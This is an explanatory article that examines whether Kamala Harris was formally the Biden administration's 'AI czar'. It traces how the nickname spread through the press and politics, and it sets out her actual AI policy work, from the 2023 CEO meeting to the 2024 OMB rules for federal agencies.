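# Was Kamala Harris the Biden administration's "AI czar"?

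## What a White House "czar" is

Kamala Harris was Vice President of the United States under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. From May 2023, news outlets, critics and some admirers called her the administration's "AI czar". In her work on AI policy, she met the heads of AI companies, gave a policy speech in London, attended an international summit on AI risk and announced rules for how federal agencies use the technology. But Biden never appointed her AI czar, and his administration had no post of that name.

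"Czar" is seldom a legal term. In Washington it is an informal name for an official whom the president puts in charge of one policy problem that involves several agencies. This makes it harder to decide whether the label fits, since someone can be a de facto czar by doing that coordinating work without being appointed to it, and an official can be called a czar while doing little of the work.

### The nickname and its history

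An official called a "czar" usually has a different formal title. The "drug czar" is the Director of National Drug Control Policy. John Koskinen, the "Y2K czar" of 1998, chaired a council that prepared government computers for the year 2000. The "pay czar" of the Obama years was the Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation, who reviewed salaries and bonuses at companies that had taken bailout money in the financial crisis. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted that the law does not give the drug policy director the title "Drug Czar", but found nothing unlawful in the office using the phrase in its own publicity.

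The fullest official treatment of the word "czar" is *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014), which the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress after a political fight over President Obama's appointees. It distinguishes several uses. Some people use the word only as shorthand for a long title. Others use it to complain that the White House is gathering power to itself. Political scientists generally use it for policy coordination from the White House, or for one appointee's intense focus on a very large problem. In a headline, "czar" can have any of these meanings, and readers often cannot tell which.

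The practice goes back at least to Franklin Roosevelt. In 1937 a committee on the management of the executive branch recommended that the president have a handful of assistants with "a passion for anonymity" and no power to issue instructions of their own. Roosevelt's order creating these posts gave the assistants no authority over anyone in a department or agency. During the war, more prominent officials ran agencies with real power. A September 1942 cartoon showed the "czars" of prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar would sit. *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent* (Relyea, 2009) also traces the first use of policy czars to the Second World War. From early on, the word was used both for advisers with no authority to give orders and for administrators with powers such as rationing goods.

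The term is still used loosely. The Congressional Research Service lists "czars" who needed Senate confirmation and others who did not. Its "water czar" was simply the Deputy Secretary of the Interior. Whether an official gets the nickname also depends on fashion. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had an administrator since 1980, but the nickname "regulatory czar" dates only from 2001.

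A president facing public anger over a problem shared by several departments can appoint a czar in a day, whereas reorganizing the government would take years. John Podesta, who ran Obama's transition, defended czars by arguing that such problems need one strong central place in the White House to keep everybody on the same strategy. The Congressional Research Service also quotes a scholar who thinks czars generally fail to solve the problem, blur the lines of authority and demoralize the officials who remain responsible for it.

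Congress's own objection to czars is about accountability. The Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge* explains that executive privilege, which lets a president keep internal advice confidential, can shield advisers who do not need Senate confirmation. In February 2009 Senator Robert Byrd, a fellow Democrat, warned Obama that White House staff could accumulate power in ways that threatened constitutional checks and balances.

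### Four questions for testing the label

Since the nickname proves so little, a claim that somebody was a czar has to rest on the facts of the job. Four questions get at most of them:

1. **Was there a title?** It need not contain the word "czar", but some named post should exist for the problem.
2. **Was there a written appointment?** This could be a statute, an executive order, a regulation or a presidential memorandum. For AI under Biden, the obvious place to look is Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.
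3. **Could the person direct agencies?** Convening a meeting is different from telling a department what to do.
4. **Did the person have a staff and budget for the task?** People and money that belong to some other job count for less.

The Congressional Research Service examined three czars to determine which were "officers of the United States", a constitutional category with special rules of appointment. Its study also showed how widely czars can differ. The Supreme Court's test, from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), is whether the person exercises "significant authority" under federal law. The Justice Department's lawyers read that as including a delegated legal power that can bind the rights of others.

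The drug czar does well on all four questions, though less well on the third than the nickname implies. Congress created the office by statute, and the director needs Senate confirmation. The director can hire staff, fund demonstration projects and certify whether agencies' drug budgets are adequate. But the director deals with other agencies mostly by coordinating, recommending, and notifying them when their policies depart from the national strategy.

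An executive order directed Obama's Director of Urban Affairs to lead and coordinate urban policy across departments. A clause in the order preserved those departments' legal authority and the budget functions of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies. The Congressional Research Service concluded that such a director might have the "ear of the President", and therefore great political influence, but still lack significant legal authority.

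The pay czar had the narrowest job but the strongest formal authority. A Treasury regulation allowed the special master to approve or reject pay packages for certain employees at bailed-out firms, and made the final determinations binding. The Treasury Secretary could dismiss the special master at any time without giving a reason.

The third question depends on this difference between influence and authority. Agencies do listen to a person who speaks for the president, but that influence lasts only as long as the president's interest. It is also hard to document from outside, whereas legal authority leaves written records. Someone who had influence but no authority might still count as a de facto czar if there is evidence of actual coordination and not just of prominence.

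The fourth question matters because Congress has used funding against such posts. Spending laws enacted in December 2011 and January 2014 barred the use of federal money for the salaries and expenses of four posts, including the White House jobs on health reform, energy and climate, and urban affairs. OMB objected that the president has a right to seek advice from whomever he likes. That was a fair constitutional point, but an adviser without a salary or an office would have little ability to coordinate policy.

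### What a vice president can do

The Constitution puts the vice president in the line of succession and makes them the presiding officer of the Senate, with a vote only to break ties. It does not give the vice president a department to run or any general power to give orders to the executive branch. Statutes add a little, such as a seat on the National Security Council. Nearly everything else a vice president does in the executive branch depends on the president's delegation.

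The law on the vice president's staff reflects this. Section 106 of Title 3 of the United States Code, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, allows the vice president to hire people to help with "functions specifically assigned to the Vice President by the President", so the assignment comes before the staff work. The vice president's office also covers many subjects, so having these employees does not show that a vice president had a staff for any particular one.

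A 2009 statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described White House policy czars as people whom the president alone appoints and who ultimately answer only to him. A vice president differs from them because voters elect the vice president and the president cannot fire one. But the president can withdraw an assignment at will, so a vice president doing executive work depends on the president much as a czar does.

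A vice president can still do a czar's job. In February 2020, President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the White House Coronavirus Task Force, giving one official responsibility for a problem that involved many agencies. But the vice presidency carries no built-in power over AI policy, so a claim that Harris ran it needs evidence that Biden gave her that authority.

### The officials Trump put in charge of AI

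In December 2024, President-elect Trump announced that the venture capitalist David Sacks would be his AI and crypto czar. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, described the position as newly created and said Sacks was expected to "guide policy" in both fields. Trump used the word "czar" himself, which leaves less doubt about whether the label applies.

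Trump's January 2025 executive orders on AI and digital assets refer to a "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" rather than a czar. The AI order told the special advisor to draw up a national action plan within 180 days, together with the president's science and national security advisers. The same officials were to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order, but agency heads had to suspend or rescind those actions. The digital assets order made the special advisor chair of a working group. Sacks therefore had a title, written duties and the power to coordinate, but there is little sign in the orders that he could command agencies.

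Sacks was also part-time. According to Lai and Lowenkron, he was to be a special government employee, a status that allows at most 130 days of work a year, and he would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets. Conflict-of-interest rules still required him to step aside from matters that could affect those assets. So even an official whom the president openly called a czar may not have much staff or budget.

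Sacks held the job until March 2026, but his influence seems to have outlasted it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes how, in late May, the White House called off the signing of an AI order, to which it had already invited company executives, after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump signed a nearly identical order in June, so the intervention may have achieved little more than a delay. Sacks was not a complete outsider, because he still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. But he helped stop a presidential signing after he had left the AI post, which is a reason not to treat the first question as decisive.

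Trump made the second appointment on 4 October 2026, naming Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, counted Clayton as the administration's second AI czar. NPR also called him the "new AI czar" in its headline, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026).

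Trump's announcement did not use the word "czar." Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement at length, and the word appears only in the outlet's headline and article. The announcement names four officials to lead the group, with Clayton first among them. The Associated Press report that ran as ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026) does not use the word at all. Journalists covering the same event on the same day disagreed about whether it made anyone a czar.

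Clayton's formal position is stronger than Sacks's was, mostly because he is also Director of National Intelligence. The Senate confirmed him to that post in July 2026, and ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* is the official notice that he took office. The post comes with a large intelligence staff and budget, and the press had nicknamed it "intelligence czar" two decades earlier. His task force is to coordinate the government's AI work, prepare plans against AI-enabled threats and report within 120 days. Its recommendations are to cover how agencies can respond better under powers they already hold, which suggests that the task force brings few new ones. Riley also notes that Vice President JD Vance will serve on it, so a vice president can sit on the government's main AI body without leading it.

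A volunteer-edited online list of American czars includes Sacks and Clayton under AI, but not Harris. The list is weak evidence, and its editors call it subjective, since it depends on whom some publication happened to nickname. They count 38 czar titles under Obama and four under Biden.

### The "border czar" dispute

Harris had already faced a similar dispute over the label "border czar". In March 2021 Biden asked her to lead diplomatic work with Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador on the causes of migration from Central America, such as poverty, violence and corruption. Republicans and some news outlets called her the "border czar". In July 2024, days after she became the likely Democratic presidential nominee, the House of Representatives passed a resolution that used the phrase in condemning the administration's border policy. Fact-checkers who reviewed the original assignment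 found that Biden had not put her in charge of the border. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, was responsible for border security. Harris's diplomatic assignment gave her no power to direct the Border Patrol, though her critics could point out that Biden had spoken of reducing migration to the southern border when he gave her the task. The White House also had a Coordinator for the Southern Border, Roberta Jacobson, who was herself called the border czar and left in April 2021. Axios, which had called Harris the border czar in 2021, acknowledged in 2024 that it had been wrong to do so.

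## How the press and politicians came to call Harris the AI czar

On 4 May 2023 Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. The same day, the conservative news site Breitbart reported that the administration had named her "AI czar" with a budget of $140 million. Neither claim matches what the White House announced, but other outlets repeated both within days. The label was still in use three years later.

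### What the White House announced on 4 May 2023

The White House (2023) published a fact sheet on its new AI measures that day. Apart from the phrase "Biden-Harris Administration", it mentions Harris once, in a sentence about the meeting, where she and "senior Administration officials" would stress to the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The fact sheet does not contain the word "czar" or any statement that Biden had given her a new post or put her in charge of AI policy.

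The $140 million was research funding from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much of the country's academic science. It was for seven new National AI Research Institutes, at about $20 million each, to work in fields such as agriculture, climate, education and cybersecurity. The announcement gave Harris no say over the money. Officials had told reporters what it was for before the meeting, and an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) reported the purpose correctly.

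In the fact sheet, the administration also promised draft rules for how federal agencies use AI. That was closer to a czar's work, but the Office of Management and Budget would write and release the rules.

A fact sheet cannot rule out a private promise to Harris. But presidents appoint czars largely to show the public that somebody has taken charge of a problem, so it would be strange to leave the appointment out of the announcement.

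### Where the two claims came from

*VP Kamala Harris Crowned as AI Czar*, an article on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection that had reader comments by 6 May, quotes a passage that also mentions the title and the budget together. According to the passage, Harris would "lead the containment effort as 'AI czar'" on a budget of "just $140 million". The passage's writer compared this with the Space Force's $30 billion budget, and the comparison made a set of research grants look like the budget of a badly underfunded government agency.

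The passage almost certainly came from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Torches Kamala Harris* reproduces two sentences from it, about Musk's fear that AI will surpass human intelligence, and credits them to the Mail. The American Spectator's *Biden Dispatches Harris as AI Cavalry*, published within days of the meeting, also says the Mail was "lampooning" Harris as the "AI czar" and gives the same budget figure.

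It is not clear whether the Mail or Breitbart published first. Breitbart's article is dated 4 May, and the Mail's appeared by 6 May, when Legal Insurrection quoted it. Either could have taken the claims from the other.

The rest of the quoted passage suggests how the mistake happened. It describes a plan to launch 25 research institutes, which would seek assurances from four companies that they would take part in a public evaluation. The fact sheet lists these as separate things. Seven new institutes would bring the national total to 25, the four companies were the ones invited to the meeting, and the public evaluation was a test of AI models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, which seven developers had already agreed to join. The writer seems to have combined everything the White House announced that day into a single program and described the most famous person involved as its leader.

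Several outlets treated the label as a real appointment. Legal Insurrection wrote in its own voice that the administration's plans "include naming Harris as AI Czar", and guessed that the White House wanted to move her into a larger executive role. Valuetainment, a media company, wrote that she had "a new title" and was overseeing the $140 million. The Western Journal reported that the White House had announced Harris would head the effort. It quoted the fact sheet at length, but none of the quoted passages put her in charge of anything. It also reported that Biden had just signed an executive order on bias in AI, but the fact sheet says he signed it in February.

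Other hostile coverage was more careful. The Daily Wire mocked Harris for being on "artificial intelligence safety duty" but correctly linked the $140 million to the seven institutes. An early American Thinker piece, *AI czar?* (2023), put a question mark after the label. Frank Schell, writing in The American Spectator, recognized the nickname as mockery and had a more substantial complaint. He thought Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser and a trained physicist, should have chaired the meeting because AI needed "leadership and coordination by a subject matter expert". Schell was questioning Harris's qualifications for the work, which would be a fair subject for argument whatever her title was.

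One reader of the Legal Insurrection article asked ChatGPT the question and posted the reply in the comments. According to the reply, there was "currently no official position of 'AI czar' in the US government". This was correct, but it was not based on that week's news, because ChatGPT's training data at the time ended in 2021.

### Musk's reply and the jokes that followed

On 7 May Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, posted a screenshot of the Breitbart headline on Twitter. He teased Elon Musk, who had been calling for regulation of AI, by asking whether he had expected the government to revive John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, to run it. "You get what you ask for, good and hard," Masad added. Musk replied that von Neumann would be "a bridge too far", but that "someone who can fix their own WiFi router" might not be too much to ask.

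Neither man questioned whether the appointment was real. Musk's reply did not contain the words "AI czar" either, but editors added them. The headline of HotAir's *Musk on Kamala* has him suggesting that the White House "appoint an AI czar" who could fix a router. The article itself was more precise, attributing the claim about Harris to Breitbart.

Greg Gutfeld, who hosts a late-night satire show on Fox, joked about Harris's AI role without calling her a czar. In a routine reported by 19FortyFive (2023), he called her "the administration's point person on AI", then compared artificial intelligence with her "natural stupidity". "Point person" is a weaker claim than "czar" because it describes a task without implying an office.

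Fox News hedged further when it interviewed people on the streets of Washington later in May. It asked whether Harris could run the White House's response to AI "if she's charged with leading it", and described Musk's tweet as a comment on her "potential role". The phrase "AI czar" does not appear in the article, although a link to another story on the same page calls her the "border czar". The wording indicates that Fox's reporters did not regard the appointment as settled. Only one of the people interviewed had confidence in her, but a few street interviews are a poor measure of public opinion.

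Commentators were less cautious. On 24 May Straight Arrow News published a commentary by Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, under a headline comparing "Kamala Harris as AI czar" to a bad sketch on the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. Gingrich himself used "czar" only about the border, but he told viewers that the White House had decided to "give her a title", which he thought unfair to her and to the country. He treated the supposed appointment as further evidence about Biden's judgment, and argued that having Harris on the ticket would make it almost impossible for Biden to win re-election.

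Much of the mockery depended on Biden having appointed Harris. If she had only attended a meeting and made a statement, he had made no foolish decision to laugh at, so critics had little reason to check whether the appointment was real.

The label came back in July 2023, when Harris was ridiculed for describing AI as "kind of a fancy thing" and saying it is "two letters". On 13 July the Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris as AI czar is 'fitting'* (2023) quoted one of the paper's journalists, Kaylee McGhee White, speaking on Sean Hannity's Fox program. White said it was fitting that Harris "was chosen to be the AI czar" because Harris needed the help. The Examiner also said in its own words that Harris had been named to the job.

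That month Musk also repeated his doubts during a live audio session on Twitter about his new company, xAI, though he said he would still meet Harris if she invited him. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Doubts Kamala Harris As AI Czar…Again* said that Harris had been "hailed as AI czar by the media". By then an outlet could attribute the label to the media in general. "Hailed" was an odd word, because people had been joking about the label for two months.

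### The label in the 2024 campaign

The term "AI czar" had been in print for more than a year by the summer of 2024, when Harris was running for president and Republicans revived the slogan "border czar", as PolitiFact's *‘Border czar’?* noted. There is very little evidence that either campaign used "AI czar".

The tone of some coverage did change that summer. In July 2024 a New York Times article reportedly used the words "As AI czar" as a plain description of Harris, and a machine-written summary changed them to "designated AI czar". "As AI czar" can describe a de facto czar, while "designated" means that someone with the power to appoint her had done so, and Biden had not.

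Reporters also began to examine Harris's work on AI. FedScoop, a trade publication about government technology, discussed her part in the voluntary commitments, the safety promises that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Engadget's *Election 2024* called her "very hands-on" in shaping the administration's approach, which describes her involvement rather than a title.

The most favorable use of the label came from Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School. He wrote an essay for *Foreign Policy* in August 2024, which his research program, Digital Planet, republished as *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*. Chakravorti thought that Harris had been a de facto czar and should campaign on it. But he rejected the claim that had started the label, writing that she "was never officially designated AI czar".

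Chakravorti was puzzled that people talked so little about Harris's AI work. He wrote that it had hardly come up in the contest and that her campaign website's biography did not mention it. He called her role as AI czar possibly "the political season's best-kept secret", which suggests that neither side was using the phrase as a slogan.

Other accounts of the campaign agree with him. Engadget found that neither candidate had made AI central. GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* noted that Harris and her party said little about AI at their August convention, and counted three mentions of it in the party platform. Harris did promise in her convention speech that America would lead the world in artificial intelligence and that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century. The law firm Mintz (2024) quoted the line in a newsletter on the candidates' AI policies. The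 line is about the future and does not claim that she ran AI policy under Biden.

The Trump campaign, Trump's running mate, JD Vance, and the Republican National Committee are not known to have used the label, although a stray example in a rally speech or a social media post would be easy to miss. There is also no sign that Harris's own campaign adopted it. The Republican platform promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order" on AI, in a passage that Fortune (2024) quoted from an Associated Press report. That wording is little evidence of how Republicans saw Harris, since the party adopted the platform while Biden was still the Democratic candidate.

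The label probably had limited value as a campaign attack. According to the same Associated Press report, AI was a popular topic but not yet a top concern for voters. Chakravorti conceded that it might lack "the political resonance of the border". Republicans who wanted to call Harris a failed czar already had the nickname "border czar", which referred to an issue many voters cared about.

### Ted Cruz's letter to RAND

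The clearest example from a politician in 2024 came from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. At the end of July, in remarks published in the committee's *Sen. Cruz* press release, he recalled having warned against the administration's executive actions on AI, "led then by Vice President Harris". He did not give her a title.

Six weeks later, on 13 September, Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted online, Cruz asserted that the White House had "announced" that Harris would become the "AI Czar" responsible for a new regulatory initiative. He put the term in quotation marks the first time, then used it three more times without them, as if it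 were her ordinary title.

In Senator Cruz's formal request for information, the footnote for the announcement cites the Breitbart article of 4 May 2023, by then 16 months old, and a Fox News story about the "fancy thing" remark, but no White House document. The footnote also seems to get the Breitbart headline wrong. It reads "Kamala Harris Names 'AI Czar'", which would mean Harris made the appointment, while the article's web address has "named".

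The title helped Cruz argue that the administration was using the supposed harms of AI as an excuse to censor speech, as he believed it had done with social media. By calling Harris the AI czar, he could treat her public remarks about disinformation as statements by the official in charge and tie them to an executive order that Biden had signed. He also linked her views to donations to her presidential campaign from leaders of AI companies and related organizations. His letter was formally Senate oversight, but with the election less than two months away, it was clearly also about Harris as a candidate.

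The phrase then appeared in coverage of the letter. On 16 September the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarized Cruz's questions to RAND under a headline that presented the title as fact, referring to "AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda".

### Use since the election

Harris lost the election in November 2024. After Trump named Sacks his AI czar, writers who called Harris an AI czar had good reason to specify that they meant Biden's.

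In September 2026, the conservative site RedState included "Biden AI czar" in the page keywords for Arama (2026), *Kamala's New AI Warning Meets Her Old 'It's Two Letters!' Explanation*, which covered the mockery of Harris's latest warnings about AI. Publishers add such keywords to help search engines, and readers do not normally see them. This one suggests that RedState expected some people to look for her under that name more than three years after the Breitbart report, though a keyword is not an argument that she held the job.

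## What Harris did on AI as vice president

Harris's main public work on AI took place between May 2023 and March 2024. The White House credited her with starting the process that led to the voluntary commitments, but the Commerce Department, OMB, private foundations or the AI companies usually did the work that followed.

### The May 2023 meeting with company heads

On the evening of 3 May 2023, an unnamed senior official told reporters by phone that Harris would lead the next day's meeting, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). When one reporter asked whether threats such as AI-assisted hacking were the National Security Council's responsibility, the official listed risks, from self-driving cars to lost jobs, but did not name anyone as responsible for them.

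Four chief executives attended: Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet; Satya Nadella of Microsoft; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The White House (2023) listed nine officials alongside Harris, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, science adviser Arati Prabhakar, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The group discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe and effective, and how to protect them from attackers.

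The White House said Biden "dropped by" the meeting with tech CEOs. The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have 'moral duty' on AI* says the meeting lasted two hours and quotes Biden telling the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He also asked them to teach the government what protections they thought society most needed.

Harris's *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023) was firmer with the companies. She wrote that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe and secure and had to obey existing law. She added that she and Biden were prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation.

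The meeting produced little. Both sides agreed that AI needed more safeguards, and the executives promised to keep talking to the administration. The White House then hosted another meeting, about cybersecurity, at the companies' request.

### The July 2023 meeting and the "two letters" remark

On 12 July Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups in her ceremonial office. They included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation; Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice. Prabhakar and two other senior White House officials joined Harris.

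Reporters heard only Harris's opening remarks. Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, timed them at eight minutes and noted that Harris planned to listen more than she talked. They included her "fancy thing" and "two letters" remark. The Independent's *Kamala Harris called out for awkward description of AI* reported that a clip of it had more than 800,000 views.

In Grabien's transcript, *Kamala Harris*, she went on to say that AI is really about machine learning, that "the machine is taught", and that part of the issue is "what information is going into the machine", because that information shapes the decisions and opinions that come out. This is a clumsy but correct account of how a system can pick up bias from its training data. It also suited the meeting, since Harris was talking about racial bias. In TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil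 rights concerns* (2023), Wiley gave the real case of an Amazon hiring algorithm that had discriminated against women because most of its data came from white men's résumés.

Harris did not need to tell ten specialists what "AI" stood for, so some of the mockery was fair. But the people in the room did not think she was ignorant of the subject. Wiley called her "so knowledgeable, so engaged", and Shuler also praised her competence. Both guests wanted something from the administration, which gave them a reason to be kind.

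Wiley asked for "real meaningful regulation" and wanted companies to find problems before anyone was harmed. Shuler warned that the government could use AI to cut public-sector jobs, which have helped many Black workers into the middle class. Other participants described older people cheated by AI-assisted scams and warehouse workers whose automated trackers pushed them to skip breaks. According to the White House, everyone agreed that the government, companies and civil society urgently needed to do more. Harris announced no new rule or program that day.

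### The voluntary commitments

Nine days later, on 21 July, Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce the first voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, bringing the total to 15. Raimondo and Zients, rather than Harris, led the second announcement.

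The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out eight promises. The companies would:

- test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, against hackers and disloyal employees;
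- help outsiders find and report security flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognize AI-generated content;
- publish what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
- make research on harms to society a priority, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as preventing cancer.

Each company decided for itself whether to keep these promises, which had no deadlines. The testing promise did not define which results should stop a company from releasing a model. The last promise required no sacrifice from the companies, because they already wanted to sell AI for medicine and science.

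Harris's connection to the commitments is the May meeting. When she went to London in November, the White House said in a fact sheet that she had convened the chief executives in May, "resulting in voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies". The September fact sheet had credited both Biden and Harris with the meeting. The claim that the meeting led to the commitments has some basis, since all four companies that attended signed in July. But the other 11 signatories did not attend, and the order of events does not show whose idea the commitments were.

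### The London speech

On 30 October Harris appeared with Biden at the White House to present Executive Order 14110. Two days later, on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, she gave her main speech on AI, a 16-minute address at the US Embassy in London.

The summit's host, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, had focused it on the most extreme dangers of advanced AI. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then turned to people whom AI was already harming. If an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and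 a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction.

She used these cases to argue for a wider definition of AI safety that would cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Losing medical care is a grave harm, and a government that focuses only on future catastrophes may miss it. The argument's weakness is that it uses "existential" in two senses. A court can release a man imprisoned because of a faulty facial recognition match, but nobody could reverse human extinction, and the two problems need different safeguards. Harris said that a government had to manage both, but not how it should divide its attention between them.

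She was also blunter about the companies than the White House had been in July. She called the voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that without regulation and strong oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers' wellbeing, public safety and stable democracy. She asked for legislation that would make AI safer "without stifling innovation", and pointed out that consumer protection and privacy laws already applied to AI companies.

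When Harris became the likely Democratic nominee in July 2024, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* treated the speech as good news for supporters of regulation. That was a reasonable reading of her attitude, but she had not endorsed a particular bill or said what a law should require, so we can infer little from the speech about the rules she would have supported.

Harris announced four main initiatives with the speech. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* gives the details:

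| Announcement | What it involved | Who was to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Guidelines, tests and evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities | The Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Draft guidance on federal use of AI | Safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, open to public comment | OMB |
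| Political declaration on military AI | Shared norms such as legal review, training and respect for the laws of war; 30 states had joined the United States | The governments that endorsed it |
| Funding for AI in the public interest | More than $200 million for work on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and transparency | Ten private foundations |

Her wording overstated her part in some of these. She told the audience that "President Biden and I have established" the AI Safety Institute, but according to the fact sheet, the Commerce Department "is establishing" it inside NIST, its agency for measurement and technical standards. The United States had already issued the military declaration in February, and Harris announced how many countries had since signed up, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

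The foundation money probably owed the most to Harris personally. She said the ten philanthropies had committed it "in response to my call", and the White House said it was meant to advance priorities she had laid out. The donors included the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Open Society Foundations, and they agreed to form a network to coordinate their grants. It is a good example of what a vice president can do by asking, since the foundations were spending their own money and no government authority was needed.

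The fact sheet also lists smaller plans. The White House would hold an online contest to build AI models that detect and block fraudulent phone calls, and the State Department would work with a coalition of 38 countries on a pledge about governments' use of AI.

### At the AI Safety Summit

Harris went to Bletchley Park on 2 November, the summit's second day. Allen (2023) had announced a week earlier, in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*, that Harris would represent the United States there. According to the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, she was to meet Sunak on the afternoon of the speech and take part in two summit sessions the next day.

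Sunak's government ran the event. The event's best-known result was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI risk. It came out on 1 November, before Harris arrived. Harris credited Sunak with bringing the leaders together when she spoke to reporters at Bletchley (*Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, 2023).

Some reports wrongly place her London speech at the summit. Nover (2024), in *What Kamala Harris means for AI*, placed its line about profound good and profound harm at Bletchley Park, and called her criticism of technology companies a "warning shot at Bletchley". Both the line and the criticism come from the embassy speech, which she gave some 50 miles away, the day before she joined the summit. The official transcript and Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) both give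 the embassy as the venue, and Harris said in the speech that she would join Sunak's summit "tomorrow".

The mistake is easy to understand. The caption on the Reuters photograph placed her in London "on the first day of the AI Safety Summit", which was right about the date but could mislead a reader about the place. Harris added to the confusion the following March, when she recalled setting out the country's vision for AI "at the AI Safety Summit in London".

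### The rules for federal agencies

She made that slip on 28 March 2024, while announcing the final version of guidance that OMB had published in draft on the day of the London speech. The memo, M-24-10, was the most forceful measure Harris announced, because agencies had to obey it.

In *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2024) described "three new binding requirements". Agencies would have to check that their AI tools did not endanger people's rights or safety. She gave the example of a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that an AI diagnostic tool did not produce racially biased results before using it. Agencies would also have to publish a list of their AI systems every year, with the risks and what they were doing about them. Finally, each agency would need a chief AI officer to oversee its use of AI.

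Harris used phrases such as "President Biden and I are requiring", but Shalanda Young, the director of OMB, signed the memo. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) based its instructions on two acts of Congress and Executive Order 14110. Agencies had 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. They could give the job to an existing official with enough expertise in AI, although news reports sometimes said they had to hire someone. Large agencies also had to set up a board of senior officials to oversee AI, and every agency had 180 days to publish either a plan for complying or a statement that it did not use AI covered by the memo.

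By the main deadline of 1 December 2024, an agency using AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety had to have minimum safeguards in place or stop using the system. The safeguards began with a written assessment of the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. If the benefits did not clearly outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The agency also had to test it in realistic conditions. Under the rules, travelers could still refuse facial recognition at airport security without losing their place in line, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024).

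There were several ways around the requirements:

- **National security:** The memo did not cover AI that formed part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies did not have to adopt the minimum safeguards.
- **The Defense Department:** It did not have to list its AI uses one by one, though it still had to report totals. Its AI outside national security systems remained subject to the safeguards.
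- **Research:** Basic and applied research fell outside the memo unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application for the agency.
- **Waivers:** A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.
- **Extra time:** OMB could give an agency up to one more year for a particular use of AI, with no renewals.

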